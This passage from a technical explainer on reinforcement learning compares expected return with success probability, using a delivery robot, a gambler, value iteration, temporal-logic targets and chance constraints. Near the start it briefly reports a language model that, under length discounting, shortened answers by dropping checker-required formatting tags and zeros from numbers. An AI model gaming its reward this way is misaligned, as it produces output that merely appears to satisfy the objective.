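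In practice, they first train without discounting and then lower $\gamma$ until accuracy on the training problems starts to fall. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this shortened the average answer from one model, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, from 218 to 170 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Accuracy held steady partly because they only considered discount factors that had matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. They also tried a range of discount factors on a smaller model, where heavier discounting reliably shortened the answers but sometimes made them less accurate.

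They also found that accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1% when they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning. The model had saved tokens in other ways, such as leaving out the formatting tags that the checker needed or dropping zeros from long numbers.

### Rewarding a margin of success

Designers often add partial credit because a weak agent learns little from a 0/1 reward. Some derive this credit from a formal description of the task. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) represents the task as a tree. Its leaves are simple requirements such as reaching one place or never entering another, and its branches combine them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives.

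Each run gets a robustness score for the whole tree. The score is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it doesn't, and its size measures the margin. The agent's reward at each step is mainly the change in this score. Over a whole run the changes add up to the final score minus a constant, so maximizing expected return means maximizing the expected final score, less any penalties for unsafe steps. Let $U$ be this net score and $U^*$ its highest possible value. Since $U$ is never positive for a run that violates the specification,

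$$P(\text{specification met})\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*}.$$

This is the earlier bound on success probability with $f = 0$ and $M = U^*$, and it has the same weakness. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that a policy that succeeds by a wide margin most of the time can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. They argue this mathematically and don't test it in an experiment.

For example, suppose a robot has to enter a circle with a radius of 1 metre, and its score is 1 minus its closest distance to the centre. One policy's closest distance is always 0.7 metres, so it scores 0.3 every time. Another reaches the exact centre in 80% of runs and misses the circle by 5 centimetres in the rest, so it averages 0.79. The second policy has the higher expected score but fails in one run out of five. The bound guarantees only a 30% probability of success for the first policy, even though it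 never fails.

If the engineer caps the score at 0.3, the policy that never fails still scores 0.3 and its bound rises to 100%, while the other policy's score drops to 0.23. However, the capped score no longer rewards the robot for going more than 30 centimetres into the circle.

The problem disappears if nothing in the environment is random. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that every policy with the highest expected return meets the specification with probability 1 if every action has a fixed result, the agent has finitely many actions, and a run with a positive score is possible from almost every starting state. Under these conditions, the agent can pick the run with the highest score, and that run is a success.

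### Penalizing failure

Another fix is to keep the rewards for speed and subtract a penalty $F$ for each failure. In the running example, A ranks above B when $F$ is above 11.3 and above C when $F$ is above 16.7, so a penalty of 20 is enough to put A first.

The right penalty depends on which policies are possible, though. Suppose another policy, a gamble, returns 10,000 in 2% of runs. A has a higher expected return than the gamble only if $F$ is above about 205. But if the robot is penalized only when it crashes, waiting in the depot returns 0, and A's expected return falls below 0 once $F$ exceeds 190. So no penalty makes A the best choice. The gamble has the highest expected return until $F$ reaches about 204, and waiting has the highest above that.

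Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a much more general limit on which rankings of policies a reward can produce when it depends only on the current state and action. One ranking they consider is close to what an engineer concerned with reliability wants. It puts policies that meet a minimum on one objective first, in order of their performance on a second objective. They show that no single reward of this kind produces that ranking, except in trivial cases such as when every policy already meets the minimum. If a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives, a fixed weighted sum of those objectives can too.

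Policies A and C show why a weighted sum fails here. Suppose the robot picks a policy at random before each run, using C with probability $c$ and A otherwise. Its success probability is $0.95 - 0.15c$ and its expected return is $9.5 + 2.5c$. An engineer who wants the highest return with a success probability of at least 0.9 should choose $c = 1/3$. But any weighted sum of the two quantities is linear in $c$, so it is highest when the robot always uses A or always uses C, unless the sum is constant and every mixture ties.

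Skalse and Abate's result concerns how a reward ranks all policies. If the reward only has to rank one particular policy first, a suitable reward always exists, at least when that policy takes a fixed action in each state. An engineer who already knew the best policy could write such a reward, but would have no need to train. Skalse and Abate defend their stricter standard by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

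The limit applies to rewards on a fixed set of states, and Farhi avoids it by adding to the state how much more return the robot needs to reach the threshold. The robot earns a reward of 1 when that amount falls to zero. Maximizing the probability of a return of at least 12 then means maximizing the probability of reaching a target set of states, which standard algorithms can do. Farhi's general equation multiplies by $\gamma$ at every step, so for $\gamma$ below 1 its solution is a discounted score rather than a probability. The version for route planning omits $\gamma$.

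### The case for expected return

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for ranking gambles by an average. They assume that a person's preferences meet certain conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, and if they prefer a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third. Any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. And if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't change the preference. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if they had assigned a number, a utility, to every outcome and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

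The median violates the last condition. C's median is 15 and A's is 10, so C ranks higher. Now suppose that the office is closed in 40% of runs, whichever policy the robot follows. The success probability drops to 57% for A and 48% for C. A's median is still 10 but C's is now 0, so the ranking flips. The mean of the worst 10% of runs becomes 0 for both, so that criterion no longer ranks A above C.

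Success probability is itself an average utility, with every success worth 1 and every failure worth 0. A defender of expected return can fairly object that these often aren't the engineer's real utilities, because some failures are worse than others. Suppose policy A delivers the parcel in 95% of runs and wrecks the robot in the rest, for a return of −1,000. Another policy delivers it in only 94% of runs but brings the parcel back when it fails, for a return of 0. Success probability ranks A higher, but if each delivery is worth 10, A's expected return is −40.5 and the other policy's is 9.4.

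A defender can also object that a fixed requirement of 95% rules out a policy that succeeds in 94.9% of runs, no matter how much better that policy is in every other way.

The other main argument for the average applies when the returns from many independent runs are added together. A beats B in most single runs, but over 35 runs B has a slightly better than even chance of being ahead, because one success by B is worth more than 35 deliveries by A. Over 10,000 runs, A earns about 95,000 and B about 200,000, give or take 14,000. A company that cared only about the total should choose B.

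### Where the defence stops

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports maximizing expected utility, which isn't the same as expected return. An engineer might value a return of 1,000 at much less than 100 times a return of 10. If utility is the square root of the return, the expected utilities are about 3.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 3.1 for C, so C ranks first. If utility instead levels off, as with $1-e^{-G/5}$ for a return of $G$, A ranks first with 0.82, against 0.76 for C and 0.02 for B.

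Skalse and Abate show that an engineer generally can't write such a utility into a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their example is a choice between a reliable return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Preferring the 5 is consistent, and economists model this kind of caution with a utility function that flattens out, like the square root. But the reward for a single step can't depend on how much the agent has already earned, so step rewards generally don't add up to the square root of the total return. An engineer can therefore accept all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and still have good reason to reject expected return.

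The argument from many runs holds only if the returns add up, the runs don't all fail for the same reason, and a failure doesn't prevent later runs. It also assumes that only the total matters. Of the 10,000 parcels that B carries, about 9,800 never arrive, and the customers who sent them don't benefit from the total return of 200,000.

The point about the severity of failures is right, and an engineer who requires only a success probability has to handle severity separately. One way is to set a second, stricter limit on the worst kind of failure, such as at most one wrecked robot in 10,000 runs. This still requires fewer judgements than a full set of utilities. It is also easier to check, because a customer or a regulator can count arrivals and wrecks without agreeing on what either is worth.

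Utilities can still help to choose the required probability. The penalty calculation above shows that A is better than C, despite being slower, if the penalty for a failure is more than 16.7 on the scale where A's successful delivery is worth 10. If the right penalty for a late or lost parcel is smaller than that, a requirement of 95% is stricter than necessary.

### Writing the requirement down

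A usable requirement for the delivery robot might read: "From the depot or the hallway, the robot reaches the office within five moves with probability at least 0.95." The hallway and tunnel routes meet it, but the ramp doesn't. The engineer has to make four decisions to write such a requirement.

The engineer has to define the event, meaning which runs count as successes, in terms that a program or an inspector can check. Reaching the office may not be enough if the parcel is damaged or the robot hit someone on the way. If the requirement is a minimum return, the definition also includes that threshold.

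Which of two policies is better can depend on the deadline, even if both are certain to succeed eventually. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) contains an example with two actions. As an illustration with our own numbers, suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.6 in every period, and the other with probability 0.5 in the first period and 0.9 in each later one. The first action is more likely to succeed within one period (0.6 versus 0.5), but the second is more likely to succeed within two (0.95 versus 0.84).

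Leaving out the deadline can also mean that no best policy exists. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* proves this for an agent that must reach its target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, at the lowest discounted cost. Suppose the robot must pay a toll of 1 to enter the tunnel but can wait in the depot for free. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each extra move it waits lowers the discounted toll by 10%, but if it waits forever, it never delivers the parcel. Every policy that delivers the parcel is therefore worse than one that delivers it a move later. A deadline prevents this by limiting how long the robot can wait. *C-Learning* (2020), which presents a method for trading speed against reliability, also argues that people usually find a fixed time limit easier to interpret than a discount factor.

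The engineer should check that some policy can achieve the **required probability**, and Farhi's curve of probability against threshold is useful for this. The optimized policy will fail as often as the requirement allows if that raises the expected return. In the mixture of A and C, lowering the requirement from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the best expected return from 9.5 to 10.3, and the resulting policy fails in exactly 10% of runs.

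A success rate of 95% averaged over twenty starting states could mean that the robot always succeeds from nineteen of them and never from the twentieth. Ayoub and colleagues report a similar average, the accuracy of their models over a set of maths problems. In their tests the models always choose the most likely next token, so apart from small numerical variations, a model gets a given problem right every time or wrong every time. An accuracy of 91% then means that the model solves 91% of the problems, and asking again doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one of the others.

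## Training for the highest success probability

An engineer who knows every transition probability can calculate the most reliable policy without any training. Learning algorithms approximate the same calculation from experience.

### The recursion for a known model

Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the target set from state $s$. It is 1 inside the target set. In every other state,

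$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, without the rewards and the discount factor. The usual way to solve it is value iteration, which keeps a table with one number per state. Each sweep computes the right-hand side for every state from the old table and writes the results into a new one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) starts the table at 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else. After $n$ sweeps, each state's number is then the highest probability of reaching the target from that state within $n$ moves.

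The first three sweeps for the delivery robot, which can take the ramp, the hallway or the tunnel, look like this:

| Sweep | Depot | Hallway | First tunnel stop | Second tunnel stop | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.936 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After one sweep, the ramp is the best action at the depot. The tunnel takes three moves, so it raises the depot's value to 1 only in the third sweep.

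### Why the table must start from 0

Suppose building work closes the hallway and the tunnel, so the robot can only take the ramp or wait in the depot. The equation for the depot is then $V = \max(0.9,\,V)$, and every number from 0.9 to 1 satisfies it. A table that starts at 0 reaches the correct value, 0.9, but if the depot's value starts at 1, it stays there, because waiting seems to lead to a state with value 1. A robot that acted on this second table would wait forever and never deliver anything.

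The ditch has the same problem. Its equation is $V = V$, so a table that starts at 1 everywhere keeps giving a robot in the ditch a probability of 1 of arriving. The correct answer is always the smallest solution. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that repeated sweeps converge to this solution from any table with no entry above its true probability, such as a table of zeros.

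Even with a correct table, a robot that breaks ties arbitrarily may wait forever. When only the ramp is open, waiting once has the same value as taking the ramp immediately, 0.9. One remedy is to record which action first raised each state's value and replace it only when another action is strictly better.

The depot and its waiting action form an end component, which is a group of states where the agent can stay forever by choosing suitable actions. According to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), a model without end components has only one solution, and value iteration finds it from any start. Known methods can convert any model to this form by merging the end components that the agent can never leave into a single failure state and shrinking each of the others to one state. For the depot, this means deleting the waiting action, which leaves $V = 0.9$.

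### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration from 0 approaches the true probability from below and may never reach it exactly. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) notes that until about a decade ago, popular model checkers had no sound rule for stopping it. They stopped when a sweep hardly changed the table, even though the answer could still be far off.

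Suppose the hallway is the only route, and is so crowded that each attempt succeeds with probability one in ten million. The robot still arrives eventually with probability 1. But the first sweep raises the hallway's value only from 0 to 0.0000001. If the program stops when no value changes by more than a millionth, it stops after that sweep and reports a success probability of almost zero. If it uses relative change instead, it stops at about 0.09, which is closer but still far below 1.

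Interval iteration solves this with a second table that starts at 1, except in failure states, and approaches the true probability from above. Once the end components are gone, both tables converge to the same values, and the program can stop when they are close enough. In the crowded hallway, the tables take about 140 million sweeps to come within a millionth of each other, but the engineer can see the remaining gap at any time.

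Software bugs can also make the answer wrong. Kohlen and colleagues mention a published alternative to value iteration whose pseudocode contained an omission that showed up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They verified their own implementation of interval iteration, including how it rounds numbers, with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

The size of the table limits all of these methods. Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limit for value iteration at a few million states. Their own method samples paths through the model and updates the upper and lower bounds only along those paths, which in some models settles the answer after visiting a small fraction of the states. (For systems with continuous positions and speeds, engineers can use certificates, which a later section covers.)

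### A gambler with four bets

A gambler has \$2 and wants at least \$6. She can bet up to four times, staking any whole number of dollars that she has. Each bet wins with probability 0.4 and adds the stake to her money; otherwise she loses the stake. Let $F_k(w)$ be her highest probability of reaching \$6 when she has $w$ dollars and $k$ bets left:

$$F_k(w)=\max_{0\le b\le w}\big[\,0.4\,F_{k-1}(w+b)+0.6\,F_{k-1}(w-b)\,\big]$$

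With no bets left, $F_0(w)$ is 1 if she has at least \$6 and 0 otherwise. The other values follow by working backwards.

| Money | One bet left | Two bets left | Three bets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| \$2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| \$3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| \$4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.496 |
| \$5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A single bet can at most double her money, so with one bet left she needs at least \$3. With two bets left and \$5, she can stake \$1. If she loses, she still has \$4 and one more chance, so her probability of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. With two bets left and \$2, she has to win both, which has probability 0.16.

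With three bets left and \$4, she can stake \$2. A win takes her to \$6, and a loss leaves her with \$2 and two bets, so her probability of reaching \$6 is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.496.

At the start she has \$2 and four bets:

- If she stakes nothing, her probability is 0.16.
- If she stakes \$1, it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.1984.
- If she stakes \$2, it is 0.4 × 0.496 = 0.1984.

Her best chance is therefore just under 20%. One policy that achieves it is to stake \$2 every time until she has \$6 or runs out of money or bets. Staking \$1 every time gives her only a 2.56% chance, because she would have to win all four bets.

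A gambler who maximizes her expected wealth doesn't bet at all. Every dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, so she keeps her \$2 and never reaches \$6. The policy of staking \$2 leaves her with about \$1.31 on average. In the earlier example, maximizing the average favoured policy B, a long shot that failed in 98% of runs. Here it favours the safest policy, which fails every time. Maximizing the success probability favours the long shot instead, so the policy most likely to reach a target isn't necessarily a cautious one.

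The best stake also depends on how many bets remain. With \$4 and one bet left, staking all \$4 is as good as staking \$2. With three bets left, staking all \$4 instead of \$2 lowers her probability of success from 0.496 to 0.4. The state therefore has to include the number of bets left or, in any task with a deadline, the number of moves left. Counting down the bets also removes the false solutions, because even betting nothing uses up one of the four turns.

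### Dead ends

A dead end, such as the ditch, is a state from which no policy can reach the target set, that is, a state where $V(s) = 0$. If the model is known, dead ends are easy to find with value iteration from 0. Any state whose value is still 0 after as many sweeps as there are states is a dead end.

Planners often minimize the expected cost of reaching a goal instead of maximizing the probability of reaching it. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) explains why this stops working when dead ends are unavoidable. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Suppose every move costs 1 and the ramp is the only route. A robot in the ditch adds 1 to its cost with every move, forever, so one run in ten has an infinite cost, which makes the expected cost infinite. A ramp that failed half the time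 would have the same infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't show that the first ramp is better.

An engineer could try to avoid this by removing the penalty for moves in the ditch. But then the robot may get a lower total penalty by driving into the ditch than by delivering the parcel. Averaging the penalty only over runs that arrive doesn't solve the problem either. That average is undefined for a policy that never arrives, and it ranks the ramp (one move) above the tunnel (three moves) because it ignores the runs that end in the ditch.

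Kolobov and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the mildest case, dead ends exist, but the agent can avoid them from its known starting state, as the delivery robot can by taking the tunnel. Value iteration on costs then fails to converge because the cost of a dead end keeps growing. Search methods that start from low estimates of cost still work, because as the estimate for a dead end rises, the search drops routes that might lead there.

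In the second case, dead ends are unavoidable but failure carries a finite penalty $D$. The paper's example is a traveller who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that she has a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get her there on time, but missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so she takes a cheaper flight with a risky connection.

Charging $D$ only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and reaches the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is

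$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D = D+\varepsilon,$$

which is higher than the cost of being in a dead end, although the goal is still within reach. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay $D$ in any state where continuing would cost at least that much.

In the third case, no finite penalty for failure is high enough. Their example is climbing Mount Everest, where failure can mean death. They propose first finding the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choosing the one among them with the lowest expected cost. This expected cost has to leave out runs that end in a dead end, because their cost is infinite.

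Without a deadline, the delivery robot succeeds with probability 1 through either the hallway or the tunnel. The hallway takes 1 + 1/0.6, or about 2.67, moves on average and the tunnel takes 3, so the two-stage rule picks the hallway. The ramp takes only one move, but the first stage already excluded it.

One objection to this rule is that even the smallest gain in probability outweighs any number of extra moves. If the ramp succeeded in 99.99% of runs, the rule would still reject it for a route that took a thousand moves but never failed. A finite penalty $D$ for failure allows a compromise. The original ramp has an expected cost of $1 + 0.1D$, which is lower than the hallway's as long as $D$ is below about 16.7. Above that, the hallway is the better choice, as it is under the two-stage rule. Kolobov and colleagues show that the two approaches agree in general once the penalty is high enough,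 but how high depends on the problem. For a ramp that fails in one run out of 10,000, $D$ would have to exceed about 16,700 before the hallway became the better choice.

The penalty $D$ also applies to a robot that gives up, so the robot can't avoid it by waiting in the depot, although waiting did let it avoid the earlier penalty for crashing.

### Reaching a return threshold

The same recursion can maximize the probability that the return is at least some threshold $\rho$. Farhi extends the state with the return still needed. After a reward of $r$, this amount falls from $\rho$ to $\rho - r$. If rewards are never negative, the run has succeeded once the amount is 0 or less. The gambler's problem already has this form, because her money determines how much more she needs to reach \$6.

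The best action can depend on how much reward the robot still needs, even when everything else is the same. Suppose the robot has one action left. It can take a certain reward of 4, or take a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average reward, 5. If the robot still needs 4, the certain reward always succeeds, while the gamble succeeds only half the time. If it needs 8, the certain reward is too small, and the gamble still succeeds half the time.

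With the larger state, the engineer can use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate $Q$ for every combination of state and action, and adjusts one estimate after each move. For a return threshold without discounting, the adjustment is

$$Q(s,\rho,a)\leftarrow Q(s,\rho,a)+\alpha\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',\rho-r,a')-Q(s,\rho,a)\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The value is fixed at 1 when no more return is needed to reach the threshold and at 0 when the run ends short of it. If the current estimate is 0.5, the best estimate for the next state is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.53.

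If the return is discounted, later rewards count for less, so the amount still needed becomes $(\rho-r)/\gamma$. A robot that needs 12 and earns 3 would still need 9 without discounting, but 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Farhi's general method subtracts $r$ without dividing by $\gamma$, so it is exact only when $\gamma = 1$.

If rewards can be negative, a run that has reached the threshold may fall below it again. The algorithm can then count the run as a success only once it has ended or future losses can no longer bring it below the threshold.

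### Farhi's routing experiments

Farhi tests the method, called R2L, on road networks where a driver must reach a destination within a time budget. The return still needed is then the time left, and the driver chooses the next junction based on this time and the current junction.

The smallest network is a grid of 5×5 junctions with two-way roads. Travel times on the roads are random and independent, with means between 1 and 5 time units and standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.5. The learned probability of arriving on time from the corner opposite the destination is below 0.5 for time budgets of up to 20 and close to 1 for budgets of 23 or more. From a junction one step diagonally closer, it is below 0.5 for budgets of up to 14 and close to 1 for budgets of 18 or more. At the centre of the grid, the learned policy is to go down when less than about 17 units are left and to go right when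 more time is left.

Farhi also reports that raising the budget from 80 to 90 increases the probability of arriving on time from 0.36 to 0.84. The 5×5 experiment has a stated maximum budget of 30, so these figures apparently come from a larger network.

The experiments don't show how much the method improves reliability. Farhi says that reliable routing may prefer slightly longer routes, but gives no on-time probabilities for a driver who minimizes expected travel time on the same networks. The difference may be small, because these travel times vary little. A route of eight roads has a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 time units, so the two methods should choose different routes mostly when average times are similar.

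Two details also make the learned values unreliable as probabilities. The listed settings include a discount factor of 0.99 for each road, although the routing equation has none. A corner-to-corner trip on the 5×5 grid uses at least eight roads, so even a route that is always on time would get a value of at most 0.92. On a 60×60 grid, the limit would be 0.31. The printed algorithm can also make values too high, because it resets a negative time budget to 0 and gives every arrival a value of 1, so a driver who runs out of time on the last road counts as on time.

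**Adding the budget to the state** greatly increases the number of states a table must cover. If time is measured in whole units, a 5×5 grid with budgets from 0 to 30 has 775 states instead of 25, and a 60×60 grid with budgets up to 240 has 867,600 instead of 3,600. For larger networks, Farhi replaces the table with a neural network. On one workstation, training took about 44 minutes and 28.8 million steps for a 10×10 grid, and about 16.5 hours and 800 million steps for a 60×60 grid. Farhi doesn't report how long ordinary training takes on these grids, so we can't tell how much of that time comes from adding the budget. With the budget in the state, though, a single training run produces a policy for every budget up to the maximum.

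### Targets in temporal logic

Some targets are sequences of events rather than places. Suppose the robot must have its parcel scanned at a desk before it goes to the office, and must never enter the yard. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The robot's task can be written as

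$$\mathrm{F}\,(\text{scanned}\wedge \mathrm{F}\,\text{office})\;\wedge\;\mathrm{G}\,\neg\,\text{yard}.$$

Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so every policy has a probability of satisfying it.

The robot's location doesn't show whether the parcel has already been through the scanner. A program therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. If the run ends on delivery, this task needs four automaton states: not scanned, scanned, delivered and violated. The engineer adds the automaton's state to the robot's location and gives a reward of 1 for entering "delivered". Maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula then means maximizing the probability of reaching a set of target states.

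Some tasks never end, such as patrolling between the depot and the office. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) uses an automaton with several sets of states that a successful run must keep visiting. The agent earns a reward for visiting one of these sets, but earns nothing more from that set until it has visited all the others. A patrolling robot therefore can't keep collecting rewards by staying in the office.

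Hasanbeig and colleagues show that their algorithm eventually finds a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, without knowing the transition probabilities or even which transitions are possible. The guarantee is asymptotic: it holds in the limit of unlimited training, but doesn't establish how good the policy is after, say, a million steps. The automaton can also be large, because its size grows exponentially with the formula's length for some kinds of formula, and doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially) in the worst case.

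### Why finite data cannot guarantee an "eventually"

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learned policy can be guaranteed to be near-optimal after finitely many steps. They require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, the policy's success probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The amount of data may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. It may grow only polynomially as the required accuracy and the model's size increase.

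They prove that such a guarantee is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the office within five moves" meets this condition. "Eventually reach the office" doesn't, because a run that hasn't arrived yet may still get there, and neither does "never enter the ditch", because a run that has been safe so far may still fail later.

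The proof uses two environments that look almost identical. They are like two buildings where a robot is in a room with two buttons. In the first building, each press of the left button opens a door to the office with probability $p$, and each press of the right button drops the robot into a pit with probability $p$. Otherwise, nothing happens. In the second building, the buttons are swapped.

A robot that knows which building it is in can keep pressing the correct button and will reach the office with probability 1. If it keeps pressing the wrong button, it will never get there. But until a door or a pit opens, the robot has no evidence about which button is which, and it can do no better than guess. The probability that nothing happens in $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, and in at least one of the buildings, the robot will then choose badly at least half the time. To keep the probability of a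 bad policy at or below $\delta$, the learner needs $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta$, or

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. The engineer doesn't know $p$, and any fixed amount of data is insufficient if $p$ is small enough.

A deadline removes the problem because it limits how much a rare transition can matter. A transition with probability one in a million has at most a five in a million chance of happening within five moves, so the robot can choose either button and still be within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the best policy. Transitions frequent enough to matter within five moves will soon appear in the data.

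Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The smaller $p$ was, the more samples the algorithms needed to have a 0.9 probability of finding a near-optimal policy.

The theorem is about guarantees that must hold in every possible environment. It doesn't imply that training will fail in a particular building, and many real tasks may have no rare transition that matters. But an engineer can't confirm from the training data alone that a particular task has none.

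### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The simplest solution is to add a deadline to the target. This restores the guarantee, but only for reaching the office by the deadline rather than reaching it eventually. If the correct button works once in a million presses, the best policy has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching the office within 1,000 moves. A policy that never reaches the office may therefore be near-optimal for that deadline.

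*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) changes the meaning of the formula instead. In its logic, "eventually reach the office" has the value $\lambda^n$ if the robot arrives after $n$ moves, with $\lambda$ below 1. This is the discounted 0/1 reward from the previous section, and it brings back the preference for fast routes. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an arrival after 1,000 moves has a value of about 0.00004, so the distant future hardly matters, and Alur and colleagues prove that finite data is enough.

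However, when $p$ is one in a million in the two-button room, even the correct button has a discounted value of only about 0.0001. Both buttons are therefore near-optimal, although the correct one leads to the office with probability 1 and the other never does.

Keeping the original meaning of "eventually" requires knowledge about the environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe one option, a known limit on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Another is a known lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. The sampling method of Brázdil and colleagues uses this lower limit when the transition probabilities themselves are unknown. If the agent stays in one region for long enough, the region is probably an end component, which lets the method set upper as well as lower limits on the best achievable probability.

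Suppose the engineer knows that every possible effect of a button press in the two-button room occurs at least once in 1,000 presses on average. Then the probability that the robot presses a button 10,000 times without seeing a possible effect is at most $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00005. An engineer can sometimes get such a limit from a simulator's code. In a real building, the limit is an assumption about events that may never have occurred in the data. If the true probability of an effect is one in a million, the engineer should expect to see no effect in 10,000 presses.

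## Maximizing return while limiting the probability of failure

An engineer doesn't always need the most reliable policy. If only 95% of parcels need to arrive, the agent can save time or energy by letting up to 5% fail to arrive. The task is then to maximize the expected return while keeping the probability of failure below a limit. This limit is called a chance constraint. Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the average total cost instead.

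### Twenty-five unsafe steps on average

In a constrained Markov decision process, every step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost could be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The agent maximizes its expected return subject to an expected-cost constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit $d$ on the average number of unsafe steps per run is 25. One policy takes 25 unsafe steps in every run. Another takes 250 in one run out of ten and none in the others. Both average 25, so both meet the limit.

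A chance constraint can distinguish between the two policies. If one unsafe step counts as a failure, the first policy fails in every run and the second fails in 10% of runs. If the engineer tolerates up to 30 unsafe steps per run, the first policy never fails, while the second still fails in 10% of runs. Which policy is safer therefore depends on the definition of failure, which the average cost doesn't take into account.

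Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the constrained process, which they call a popular model for safe reinforcement learning. They guarantee safety "with high probability". This probability is the level of confidence that the average cost stays below the limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar guarantee for every episode of training. Their algorithm draws many plausible models of the environment and only uses policies that meet the cost limit in all of them. Even with 99% confidence, a guarantee of this kind allows a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every run.

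Averages are popular because they are easy to compute with. The average cost obeys a Bellman equation, just like the expected return. As Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, linear programming solves the whole constrained problem if the transition probabilities are known. A failure probability doesn't fit this scheme directly, because a run counts as a failure after its first unsafe step, and further unsafe steps don't change that.

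Adding a flag to the state can make the average cost equal the failure probability. The flag switches on at the first unsafe step, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 only at that moment, so each run has a total cost of 0 or 1. The flag makes the state space larger, and it leaves the agent with very little to learn from, since most runs of a reasonably safe policy have zero cost.

### When a limit on the average also limits the probability

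Let $U$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. A run that fails has at least one, so

$$P(U\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[U].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the failure probability is also at most $\delta$. An engineer who wants at most 5% of runs to fail can require an average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run.

This is usually far stricter than necessary. The exact relation is

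$$P(U\ge 1)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U\ge 1]},$$

where the denominator is the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. If failed runs have 250 unsafe steps on average, limiting the overall average to 0.05 allows only one failed run in 5,000. A limit of 12.5 would have been enough for 5%, but the engineer can't know that before seeing how the trained policy fails. If every run ends at its first unsafe step, the denominator is 1 and nothing is lost.

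Discounting weakens the guarantee, because an unsafe step late in the run hardly adds to the discounted cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. They subtract an allowance of $\delta/n$ from the cost of each of the $n$ steps and require the average discounted total to be at most 0. The failure probability is then at most

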